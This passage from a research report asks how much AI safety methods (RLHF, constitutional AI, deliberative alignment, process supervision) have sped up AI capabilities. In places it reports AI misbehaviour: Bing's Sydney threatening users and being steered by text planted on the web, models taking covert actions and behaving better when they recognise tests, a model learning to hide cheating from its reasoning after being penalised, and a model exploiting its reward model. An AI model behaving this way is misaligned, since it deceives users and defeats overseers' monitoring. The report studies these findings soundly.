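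Under the proportional rule, $2.9 billion corresponds to a speedup of two to five days. Habryka's multiplier of three to five raises that to only about one to four weeks, the same as Christiano's final range. Whether the money would have come a few months later anyway therefore matters about as much as where it went. The calculation leaves out racing, which could last longer than the three and a half months if it permanently changed how Google and Microsoft behaved.

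Some effects could also offset any speedup. ChatGPT made politicians pay attention to AI sooner, which might lead to earlier regulation. Christiano argued that if companies had held back useful systems, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they caught up. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. None of these effects have been quantified, and people who disagree about them can defend almost any estimate of the speedup from zero to several months.

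### Was Bing the missing comparison?

In February 2023, a few weeks into the argument, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some early users. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural experiment. Microsoft had apparently spent months on the next best method, and he judged the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

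Other participants doubted that Microsoft had used the next best method well. One noted that Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not. Neither of those two models had been trained with RLHF in the narrow sense. The comparison may therefore be between good RLHF and poor supervised training. Habryka found this plausible but was sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

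Bing differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, so people could steer it by publishing text for it to find, and some did, as Branwen himself pointed out. In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 that it had customised for search. The two chatbots therefore had different underlying models as well as different training, and a stronger model could behave worse if it was better at playing along with a hostile conversation.

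Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have published how they trained the version of Sydney that misbehaved. The claim that it had no RLHF is still an inference from its behaviour, and Habryka uses the same behaviour to show what happens without RLHF. If Sydney did have some RLHF, the case shows only that a company can apply the method badly.

Microsoft's first remedy was also much simpler than either side had suggested. Within two weeks, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, because the worst behaviour tended to occur in long ones. It kept the product running and later relaxed the limit. The limit was the kind of crude fix that Christiano had said could deal with many obvious problems. But it made the chatbot less useful, so Habryka could fairly reply that a company without RLHF would have had a worse product to sell. The Bing case is some evidence that preventing bad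 answers was hard in early 2023, but weak evidence that only RLHF could do it.

### How much of ChatGPT's effect belongs to RLHF?

Both estimates in weeks are for the release of ChatGPT. The effect of RLHF research depends on how much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, which makes the disagreement much wider. Habryka attributed at least half of the impact to RLHF, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought a chatbot trained with supervised learning would have had a very similar effect. If that means RLHF deserves a tenth of the credit, its share of his one to four weeks is about one to three days.

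A figure of that size fits what Christiano wrote about his own influence. In a footnote he added later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in those years but not among the top ten. Christiano had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and Habryka had an interest in a high one because he had spent two years arguing that RLHF would remove commercial bottlenecks.

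The research may also have sped up commercial AI by encouraging OpenAI to build larger language models, an effect that neither of them counted under RLHF. Christiano thought the stronger case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has since said that his team scaled up those models because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. One of his co-founders said the team also wanted to forecast where AI was heading. If Amodei is right, the plan to use human feedback was part of the reason for GPT-3, which probably did far more for commercial AI than the PPO step in ChatGPT. But others were also making language models larger at the time, so here too the size of the effect depends on how soon they would have reached the same scale.

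The evidence favours Christiano on the reinforcement learning step alone. The measured gain over supervised training was moderate, and much of ChatGPT's success came from a better model and an interface that anyone could use. No comparison comes close to isolating the effect of human feedback research as a whole, including the ratings used in "supervised" models and the motive it gave for scaling. OpenAI stated publicly that it had put alignment research into a product, which is about as certain as evidence of adoption gets, but estimates of the counterfactual effect still range from a day to two months.

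## What do today's deployed systems reveal about the use of safety methods?

AI companies' own documents confirm that they use some safety methods in the models they release. The documents rarely show how much a method changed a model, and almost never show whether it made the model more capable. Anthropic trains its Claude models with constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback according to written principles. OpenAI has trained reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, spread widely through research on mathematics, but the Chinese company DeepSeek tried it in large-scale training and listed it among its failures.

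### Grading the evidence

A company usually publishes a system card or a technical report when it releases a model. System cards mostly cover tests of the model's capabilities and safety, while technical reports give more detail about training. Companies also make statements in blog posts and interviews, which are shorter and harder to check. Some developers release their training code. A software library's support for a method shows that people can use it, but not that a particular company did.

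Occasionally the evidence comes from a model's output. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's values that was not in its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Language models can invent plausible documents, so the finding needed confirmation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Amanda Askell of Anthropic quickly confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. Anthropic published the full text in January 2026.

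| Grade | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The developer cites or discusses the method | A technical report lists a safety paper among its references |
| Test | The developer tried the method, perhaps without success | DeepSeek's attempt at process supervision |
| Use | The developer trained or ran a released model with it | Anthropic's account of how it trained Claude Opus 4.6 |
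| Measured effect | The developer compared the model with a version that lacked the method | OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with a version that had only supervised training |

Even a measured effect can leave the main question open, because most published comparisons cover safety or ability but not both.

Some uses don't fit the scale well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using interpretability methods to investigate the model's behaviour before release. The company used its safety research, but it didn't use the methods to train the model or run it for customers, so they count as a test under this report's definition of adoption.

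### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in a 2022 paper of that name. They started with a model trained to be helpful even when a request was harmful. It answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using a written principle and rewrote it. They then trained it on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each request, and a feedback model chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human judgements about harm in an otherwise ordinary RLHF procedure, though people still judged helpfulness.

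Human evaluators found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic had told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the result partly reflects a preference for models that explain a refusal instead of dodging the question, which makes them more useful as well as safer.

Google researchers later measured the two separately. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained models on feedback from another model, which was given instructions much simpler than a constitution. They compared the resulting models with models trained on human feedback and with a supervised baseline.

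| Measure | Supervised baseline | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred them to the baseline's | does not apply | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred it to the baseline's | does not apply | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

AI feedback made the models about as useful as human feedback did, and less harmful. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI feedback cost less than a tenth as much to collect. The saving could easily be the larger externality, because a company can spend the money on training for any purpose.

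There is good evidence that developers use safety methods in released models, but poor evidence of the methods' effects. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic says it used "a variety of techniques", including RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. The passage gives no breakdown by technique and no measured effect. Fortune (2026) describes the published constitution as central to the method and gives the same outline of critique and revision. Anthropic says the constitution applies to its "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Newer cards have not added the missing details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section of Anthropic's November card.

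Anthropic could probably measure part of the effect. While developing Opus 4.6, it made "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training and tested them for dangerous abilities. Running the same versions on ordinary coding and reasoning tests would show how much harmlessness training as a whole hurts or helps performance. It wouldn't isolate the effect of the constitution, which is only one part of that training.

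The clearest use of constitutional AI for capability is by DeepSeek, a competitor of Anthropic. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, DeepSeek writes that it used the constitutional AI approach and cites Anthropic's paper. It needed feedback on open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, so it had the model judge answers by voting. The company credits this with a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations" but gives no figure. This is an externality in the sense of usefulness, and it reached a widely used product. Its size depends on how soon DeepSeek would have used a model as a judge anyway, and many groups were already doing so by 2024.

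### Deliberative alignment

A model trained with constitutional AI learns from judgements based on the principles, but it need not consult them when it answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a reasoning model to consider its safety policy before answering. The researchers gave the model prompts together with the relevant part of the policy, and collected answers in which it reasoned about the policy first. A second model, which could also see the policy, filtered out the poor answers. The researchers then removed the policy text from the prompts and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy by itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that complied with the policy.

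OpenAI used the method for its o1 models. Compared with GPT-4o, o1 was better at refusing harmful requests that used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training), and it also refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 was a stronger reasoner in general, so this comparison mixes the effects of the safety training and a better model. In a more informative experiment from the paper, OpenAI removed the safety data from one or both stages of training for a version of o1-mini. The version with safety data in both stages complied with the policy much better than the version with none. This experiment comes close to measuring the method's effect on a released model, but only for safety.

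*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on deception. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short policy against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 tests unlike the training data, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

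The best measurement of how much safety training reduces ability comes from academics working with open-weight models. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang, Tu and colleagues built 1,000 examples in which a model reasons about safety policies, and trained DeepSeek's released reasoning models on them. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, while scores on five reasoning tests fell by an average of 1.1%. Training a model to reason about safety policies therefore seems to make it slightly worse at mathematics and similar tasks, if it has any effect on them. But results from a small academic dataset may not hold for OpenAI's much larger training runs.

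The method could still make models more useful to the companies that run them. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a customer's written policy, reason about it and use it to classify content. One of OpenAI's examples is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Deliberative alignment also trains models to reason about a written policy, but here the customer chooses the policy. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what this is worth, and any strong reasoning model could do some of it without special training.

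### Process supervision

Process supervision checks each step of a model's reasoning during training. If two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, training that checks only the final answer rewards both, but process supervision would penalise them. Safety researchers liked the idea because it encourages reasoning that people can follow and approve, while rewarding results alone can encourage a model to reach them by methods nobody wanted.

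In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a reward model on the individual steps of a solution was both safer and more effective than training it on final answers. They collected about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and trained a reward model to predict them. For each test problem, a language model wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that safety improved performance instead of reducing it, and hoped it would encourage others to adopt the method.

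The two benefits need separate measures, as earlier work at DeepMind shows. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that, on simpler problems, rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, and needed fewer labels. Feedback on the steps mainly improved the reasoning. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. This was mostly a safety gain, at least for anyone who wants to be able to check a model's work.

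Mathematical reasoning researchers mostly wanted correct answers. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with automatic ones, which scored each step by how often solutions continuing from it reached the correct answer. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these scores raised its accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Automatic labels made the method much cheaper, but they also made it depend on final answers again. In January 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that such labels were worse than human ones at identifying faulty steps. It also found that the usual test of reward models, choosing among finished solutions, can favour models that tolerate bad reasoning as long as the answer is right. A paper can therefore count as using process supervision under any coding scheme while keeping little of what made it a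 safety method.

DeepSeek's report on R1, also from January 2025, listed the method among its unsuccessful attempts. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory, and human labels would not scale. The model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's errors, so the reward model needed retraining. DeepSeek accepted that a step-by-step reward model was good at choosing among finished solutions, the task that Lightman and colleagues had tested, but concluded that it did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. Instead, the company mostly rewarded correct final answers that a program could check. A preliminary model trained this way improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition.

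DeepSeek later returned to judging the reasoning, in a different form. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, it trained a model to grade whole proofs for rigour and used the grades as rewards. DeepSeek explained that a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that a proof has no final answer to check. With heavy computation, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The grader scores a complete proof, so this isn't process supervision as Lightman and colleagues defined it. It is hard to tell whether the method came from their work or from the obvious needs of theorem proving.

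Some safety researchers have become wary of rewarding a model's reasoning at all. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating in its reasoning, and with enough of this training it learned to cheat without writing about it. Process supervision, which rewards correct reasoning steps, is different from penalising suspicious thoughts, but both influence the text that safety researchers want to use for monitoring. A company that uses process supervision may therefore be adopting a method whose safety benefit is now in doubt.

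### How much companies disclose about training

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and only 9 that stayed exactly the same. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

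The few questions about training methods changed little, and companies disclosed less on those too. Only about half of the companies described the stages of training and what each stage was for. Only IBM released code that would let outsiders train and run its model. Eight companies listed the safety measures they had added after the main training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well theirs worked. No company published enough for an outsider to repeat those evaluations.

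Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 4 out of 5 on safety measures in the model, but neither scored more than 3 out of 34 on the data, computing power, methods and other resources used to build it. If a company uses the same method both to reduce harmful answers and to improve its coding data, outsiders are much more likely to learn about the first use. System cards therefore probably understate capability externalities, even when every sentence in them is true.

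In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris considers alignment training the most important subject on which employees know much more than outsiders. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know very little about how leading companies do it or how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capability. Still, he guesses that overall, a job at such a company would help him only about as much as seeing public information and rumours two and a half months early. Shlegeris is a well-connected safety researcher, so most outsiders are further behind than he is.

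### Withheld papers and unreleased models

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A six-month delay would have little effect on a citation trace covering ten years, but the newspaper also reported that the company had blocked some papers that could have embarrassed it or a rival.

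Shlegeris gives older examples of delay. OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew an important result about how to divide computing power between model size and training data before DeepMind published it. Such delays also distort estimates of the counterfactual effect, because an idea that looks new on publication may already be in use elsewhere.

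Publication counts can't show how much research they leave out. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. He found that safety's share of the research had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that he had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic site. They also argued that leading companies publish very little of the work that improves their main language models, so Finke couldn't see most of the total against which he measured safety research.

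The strongest models are now partly hidden from the public as well. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In the replies she quotes, neither spokesperson disputed that the stronger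 models exist.

Under the definition used here, a safety method in Model 2 would count as adopted, because people outside the research team use the model. The method could also affect public products if they are trained on data that Model 2 generates. But customers can't test the model, and the companies choose what to publish about it. Shlegeris expected something like this. Competition was pushing companies to release models quickly when he wrote, but he warned that a company confident of its lead would feel less pressure to do so.

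New disclosure rules may not help the public much. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour non-public disclosure. A regulator could then learn which safety methods a company uses, but researchers trying to measure externalities could not.

### Why adoption is easiest to see at companies that publish

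On the transparency index, the published scores average about 50 points for the five open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, and about 35 for the eight others. Most of the difference comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the open-weight average falls to about 39. Weights alone reveal little about how a model was trained. Outsiders know that OpenAI used deliberative alignment on its open-weight gpt-oss models because the company said so in the model card. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

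Open weights let outsiders run experiments. *STAR-1* added safety training to DeepSeek's models and measured the result, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with o1. This works best for methods that researchers can add to a finished model with few resources. Methods that a company applies throughout training, or that monitor a model while customers use it, are much harder to study this way and will have fewer measured effects.

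Failures are also easier to find at companies that publish. Process supervision has a mixed record partly because DeepSeek published its problems with the method. OpenAI, which promoted process supervision, has not disclosed whether it used step-by-step rewards to train o1. A closed company that tried constitutional AI and abandoned it would probably not have announced that. Comparing the public records of these methods may therefore make process supervision look less successful than it is.

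Counting only public confirmations can greatly distort comparisons between areas of safety research. Suppose eight companies use a training method from one area and eight use a method from another. If all eight users of the first method publish their training steps but only two users of the second do, an investigator will report eight adoptions against two, although the real numbers are equal. Investigators can partly correct for this by recording a company's silence as unknown instead of as no use, and by comparing areas only among developers that describe every stage of training. Only about half of the 13 companies in the latest index do so, and the index does not cover the strongest models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

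## What do interviews and surveys of researchers add?

Interviews and surveys can reveal uncited influence, but so far they have mostly recorded what safety researchers believe about other people's work. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published interviews or surveys of capability researchers about which safety work they used or what they would have done without it.

Interviews and surveys of researchers could identify papers that a team used without citing them, as well as ideas that failed. If a company spends four months on a safety method and then gives up, the paper that inspired the attempt has slowed the company down. DeepSeek published a failure of this kind, but most failed experiments never appear in a technical report.

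The nearest existing study, *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), examines interpretability's influence on language processing research. It combines a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, hand annotation of 556 papers and a survey of 138 people in the field. Papers outside interpretability often cited interpretability work. Researchers considered this work important for progress and used its findings and terminology in their own.

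This is rare testimony from people who use the research. But they were asked about work that aims to understand language systems, and much of it doesn't state safety as a goal. Calling the work "important for progress" also doesn't show how much later the progress would have come without it, and someone who borrows only a term may have gained very little.

Many respondents to a survey about safety research also wouldn't recognise that research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, of whom 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most had not heard of scalable oversight or of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. An engineer who doesn't know the term "scalable oversight" could still use a method that came from it, but would truthfully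 answer "none" when asked which safety research had helped. It is therefore better to ask about particular methods and papers than about "safety research".

### What safety experts told McLean

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was which research would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, and whether that research could backfire. McLean often phrased the second part as whether it could speed up AI capabilities.

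Participants commonly objected to the question, saying that any useful safety research could in principle help capabilities and that the alternative was to do none. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought work was harmful if it added raw power without adding understanding or control. She thought work that greatly improved understanding was worth doing even if it sped up progress, and she expected much of it to do so "somewhat". Richard Ngo preferred to separate engineering, which tries to build powerful systems quickly, from science, which tries to understand them. McLean had worried that better understanding would mainly help developers, but came away convinced that it was good on average.

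These answers are mostly about whether a side effect is acceptable. Cotra's "somewhat" is about the closest anyone came to saying how large it is.

McLean also asked what mistakes the safety community had made. Five respondents thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. People worried about safety had helped found these companies, and Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change. He said it felt "a little bit true" that the community had contributed to a race, but he didn't know how true it was. Adam Gleave thought creating hype about AI was one of the big mistakes. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT made policymakers pay attention.

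Cotra had nearly the opposite complaint about some groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These groups kept results secret partly because they feared helping AI developers, and she took the secrecy as a sign that the results weren't very good.

When these experts talked about having sped up AI, they talked about companies and publicity. McLean's account of the mistakes includes no paper whose method capability researchers took up. Founding a company leaves no citation, so if the experts are right, a citation trace would miss the largest effect. But they may have thought of companies first because companies are so visible.

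The interviews can't settle this. McLean chose people for their seniority and varied opinions, and partly because they were easy to track down. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The questions changed between interviews and not every topic came up each time, so "five respondents" means that at least five held the view, and the other twelve did not necessarily disagree.

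### The argument over publishing interpretability research

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked several researchers whether people should publish interpretability work that might also help capabilities. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves thought such work had so far led to very few capability gains. They didn't think the question had a general answer, and suggested showing riskier findings to a few trusted people first.

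Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that the field had done little for capabilities so far. He thought it had done little for alignment either, because "we aren't very good at it". He would consider whether a result directly helped capability researchers, but thought indirect effects were too hard to track and that newcomers worried about them far too much. Another contributor, who gave only the name Lucius, also agreed that the field had done little for capabilities so far, but he was much more worried about the future. He thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2, and that anyone who understood them that well could probably also improve them enormously. He therefore wanted researchers to agree on rules for secrecy while they still had time.

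Others disagreed about where the danger lay. Stephen Casper said that many interpretability tools make a model perform worse, and that RLHF was the safety method actually changing the world. A contributor named Richard wanted to publish almost everything and thought the field had much bigger problems. Nate Soares of MIRI would have liked a large interpretability community that shared its results only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

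The contributors who discussed the past mostly agreed that the effect had been small, which fits the modest gain from H3. They disagreed in their forecasts. Researchers who answer Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire also have to make forecasts.

Two commenters proposed a way to collect evidence while arguing about Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic whose articles explain what happens inside neural networks. One said that machine learning courses often assign his work, so people clearly think it makes them better engineers. The other replied that teachers choose it because it is interesting and well presented. They considered asking good machine learning engineers what to read to improve, and betting on whether any of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most recommended.

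Olah's admirer would bet at two to one, but not at even odds, that an article would make the list, which implies a chance of between a third and a half. The sceptic put the chance at about a fifth, so both should have been happy to bet against each other at two to one. Nobody appears to have run the survey, which would have been cheap. A place on the list would show only that engineers value an article, though. A third participant noted that Olah's article on backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, was probably replaceable, since a Stanford course had a similar explanation. That article could be on every engineer's list and still have a *D* (the share of a gain that depended on it) close to zero.

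The discussion contained very little testimony from capability researchers, all of it second-hand. One participant had talked to several deep learning researchers who named Gwern Branwen as an influence. Branwen publishes mostly on his own website, so a citation index would miss most of this influence. The sceptic doubted that Branwen accounted for even 0.1% of the variation in AI capabilities, and the reply was that almost no individual does. Participants also argued about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help the company's capability work. Several guessed, but an interview with the team would have been more informative.

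### Two studies that worked backwards from the product

In the 1960s, two American government agencies traced finished products back to the research behind them and reached nearly opposite conclusions about the value of basic science.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how the Defense Department tried to find out whether its research spending was paying off. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems and other pieces of military equipment, such as the Minuteman missiles and the Mark 46 torpedo, for science or technology that an earlier system with the same job had not used. They asked the person using each new idea where it had come from, interviewed that source, and so on until they reached the originator. In this way they documented 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that tested it.

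The Hindsight teams worked backwards because the people who produce knowledge, especially basic knowledge, seldom know about many of its eventual uses. For the same reason, safety researchers are the wrong people to ask what capability teams took from their papers. The Hindsight teams also found that ideas moved from science to technology, and from technology to weapons, largely through personal contact, which a reference list doesn't record.

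Only 9% of the classifiable events fell into the department's "research" category, and 98% of the scientific events came from work on a recognised problem. Undirected science, done to extend knowledge without a practical problem in view, was almost absent.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) studied five major innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. All five originated in research without a practical mission. Such research made up about 70% of the events the study traced.

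| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | National Science Foundation, which funds basic research |
| Starting point | 20 military systems, mostly compared with their predecessors | Five major innovations |
| How far back it looked | To 1945 | To the 1850s in some cases |
| Role of science without a practical goal | Almost none | About 70% of events |

The period covered explains part of the difference. Hindsight's final report notes that research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Research that slow would mostly have happened before Hindsight's starting date. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events took place at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

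But a shorter period can't explain the whole gap between Hindsight and TRACES. Out of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were non-mission research, and 21 of those fell within the last 20 years. Even if all 30 other events were that recent, non-mission research would still make up 21 of the 51 recent events, or 41%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices. For example, the Hindsight teams counted only what was new since the previous weapon, which favours late improvements over the older science that both weapons shared.

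The teams also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a small manufacturing improvement. They counted uses without measuring *G*, the gain from each use. The Hindsight report concedes that basic science was comparatively valuable when it did contribute to a weapon.

A study of AI would also have to choose how far back to look. If an interviewer asked an engineer where a company's preference training came from, the engineer might name a method published last year. The interviewer would reach the 2017 work on Atari games only by asking where that method came from, and then asking the same about its predecessor. Investigators should therefore decide in advance how far back to look, and report how the result changes when they look further.

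### Memory, credit and silence

Interviews like these can give fairly repeatable results. Two Hindsight teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The funding sources and kinds of organisation involved were essentially the same in both sets. But if the same engineers give both teams the same mistaken account, both teams will record it.

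The Hindsight teams sometimes accepted claims to an invention without patents or other documents, even when they had doubts. This mattered little because they wanted to learn what kind of workplace produces useful ideas. In a study of externalities, an error about who had the idea first could credit a safety paper with a gain that came from someone else's work.

People may also misremember their motives. One contributor to *defining alignment research* argues that researchers can judge their own motivations much more easily than the long-term impact of their work. That is probably true when they start a project. Years later, though, they know how it turned out, and someone whose method became a product may sincerely remember having had safety in mind all along, or never having cared about it. Investigators should therefore rely on documents from the time to establish a paper's aim and use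 interviews to learn what happened afterwards.

The wish for credit can also distort the answers. The Hindsight team that studied the Minuteman II missile noticed that companies readily supplied reports of their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the time, records or motivation to do so. In AI safety, researchers who want the field to look useful have a reason to exaggerate its influence on products, while those who fear they have done harm have a reason to play it down. The same person may do both for different audiences. The conflicting accounts of RLHF's role in ChatGPT came from people with opposing interests in the answer. Capability engineers, like inventors, may also understate how much they relied on other people's work.

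Confidentiality contracts often limit what interviewers can learn from the people who know most about what a company borrowed from safety research. McLean notes that safety researchers at leading AI companies are under contracts that restrict what they can say about their employers, in some cases for life.

Sponsors can also influence a study. The Defense Department concluded that research aimed at military problems was worthwhile, and the National Science Foundation reached the same conclusion about basic research. In 1966, the foundation and the White House's science office raised concerns about a draft of the Hindsight findings, which called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. The published version said that recent science had contributed most when it was directed at a goal.

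### A better interview study

A better study would begin with capability gains and work back to their sources. Investigators could randomly pick 20 changes to the training or design of released models from technical reports, so that famous cases like RLHF don't dominate. They should also include some abandoned projects, because the Hindsight teams examined no unused ideas and so had nothing to compare their successes with.

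The interviewer would ask an open question about where the idea came from before showing the engineer a list of papers. The engineer would then rate how much each paper had influenced the work. The list would mix safety papers that the team had cited with uncited placebo papers, as in the survey of inventors. It could also include one or two invented titles, to show how readily people claim influence from a paper that doesn't exist. The word "safety" should not appear on the list, since some engineers wouldn't recognise the label and others might react to it.

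Interviewers would next ask what the team would have done without the paper, including what its second choice was, whether anyone else in the company had the same idea, and how many months the alternative would have taken. Two people from each team should answer separately. Suppose a method was in use for 20 months, and one engineer thinks the team would have found it 2 months later without the paper, while a colleague thinks 8 months. Then *D* is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the investigators should report that range instead of an average, which would hide the disagreement. They might be able to tell which estimate is closer from dated experiment logs and internal messages.

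To measure how much the study's stated purpose affects engineers' answers, investigators could tell a random half of them that it is about how research reaches products, and the other half that it is about whether safety research speeds up AI. If the second group reports much less influence from the same kinds of paper, reluctance to admit harm is probably part of the reason.

An old survey technique could help with questions that people are afraid to answer. Each engineer privately rolls a die before answering, for instance, whether their team has used unpublished safety research to improve a model's abilities. Anyone who rolls a 1 says yes, anyone who rolls a 6 says no, and everyone else tells the truth. No single "yes" reveals anything definite, but the investigator can still estimate the true share:

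$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share who said yes} - 1/6}{2/3}$$

If 30 of 100 engineers say yes, the estimate is 20%. The protection makes the estimate less precise, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, compared with about 8 if everyone had answered directly and honestly. It also wouldn't release anyone from a contract, so companies would still have to agree to take part.

Getting that agreement may be harder than designing the questions. Each Hindsight team had about three months per system, and at that pace one team would need five years to cover 20 changes. The organisers used Defense Department staff partly because they expected companies to respond more readily to a government agency than to a private contractor. A government body might also get better access to AI companies today, but engineers could be more guarded with an agency that might regulate their employer.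 University researchers could promise anonymity more convincingly, though companies could refuse to take part.

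## Can this evidence rank areas of safety research?

This evidence can't yet rank areas of safety research, because there are too few documented cases and some kinds of influence are much easier to find than others. Researchers have ranked areas anyway, first by judgement and later by comparing the test scores of AI models.

### Rankings by judgement

Besides truthfulness, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the safety goal of learning people's preferences about tasks, such as which of two summaries is better, tends to advance capabilities. People prefer smarter assistants, so training on such preferences can amount to making a model smarter. They suggest modelling more lasting values instead, such as knowledge and friendship. They consider anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs, a safer choice. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve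 detection without improving accuracy.

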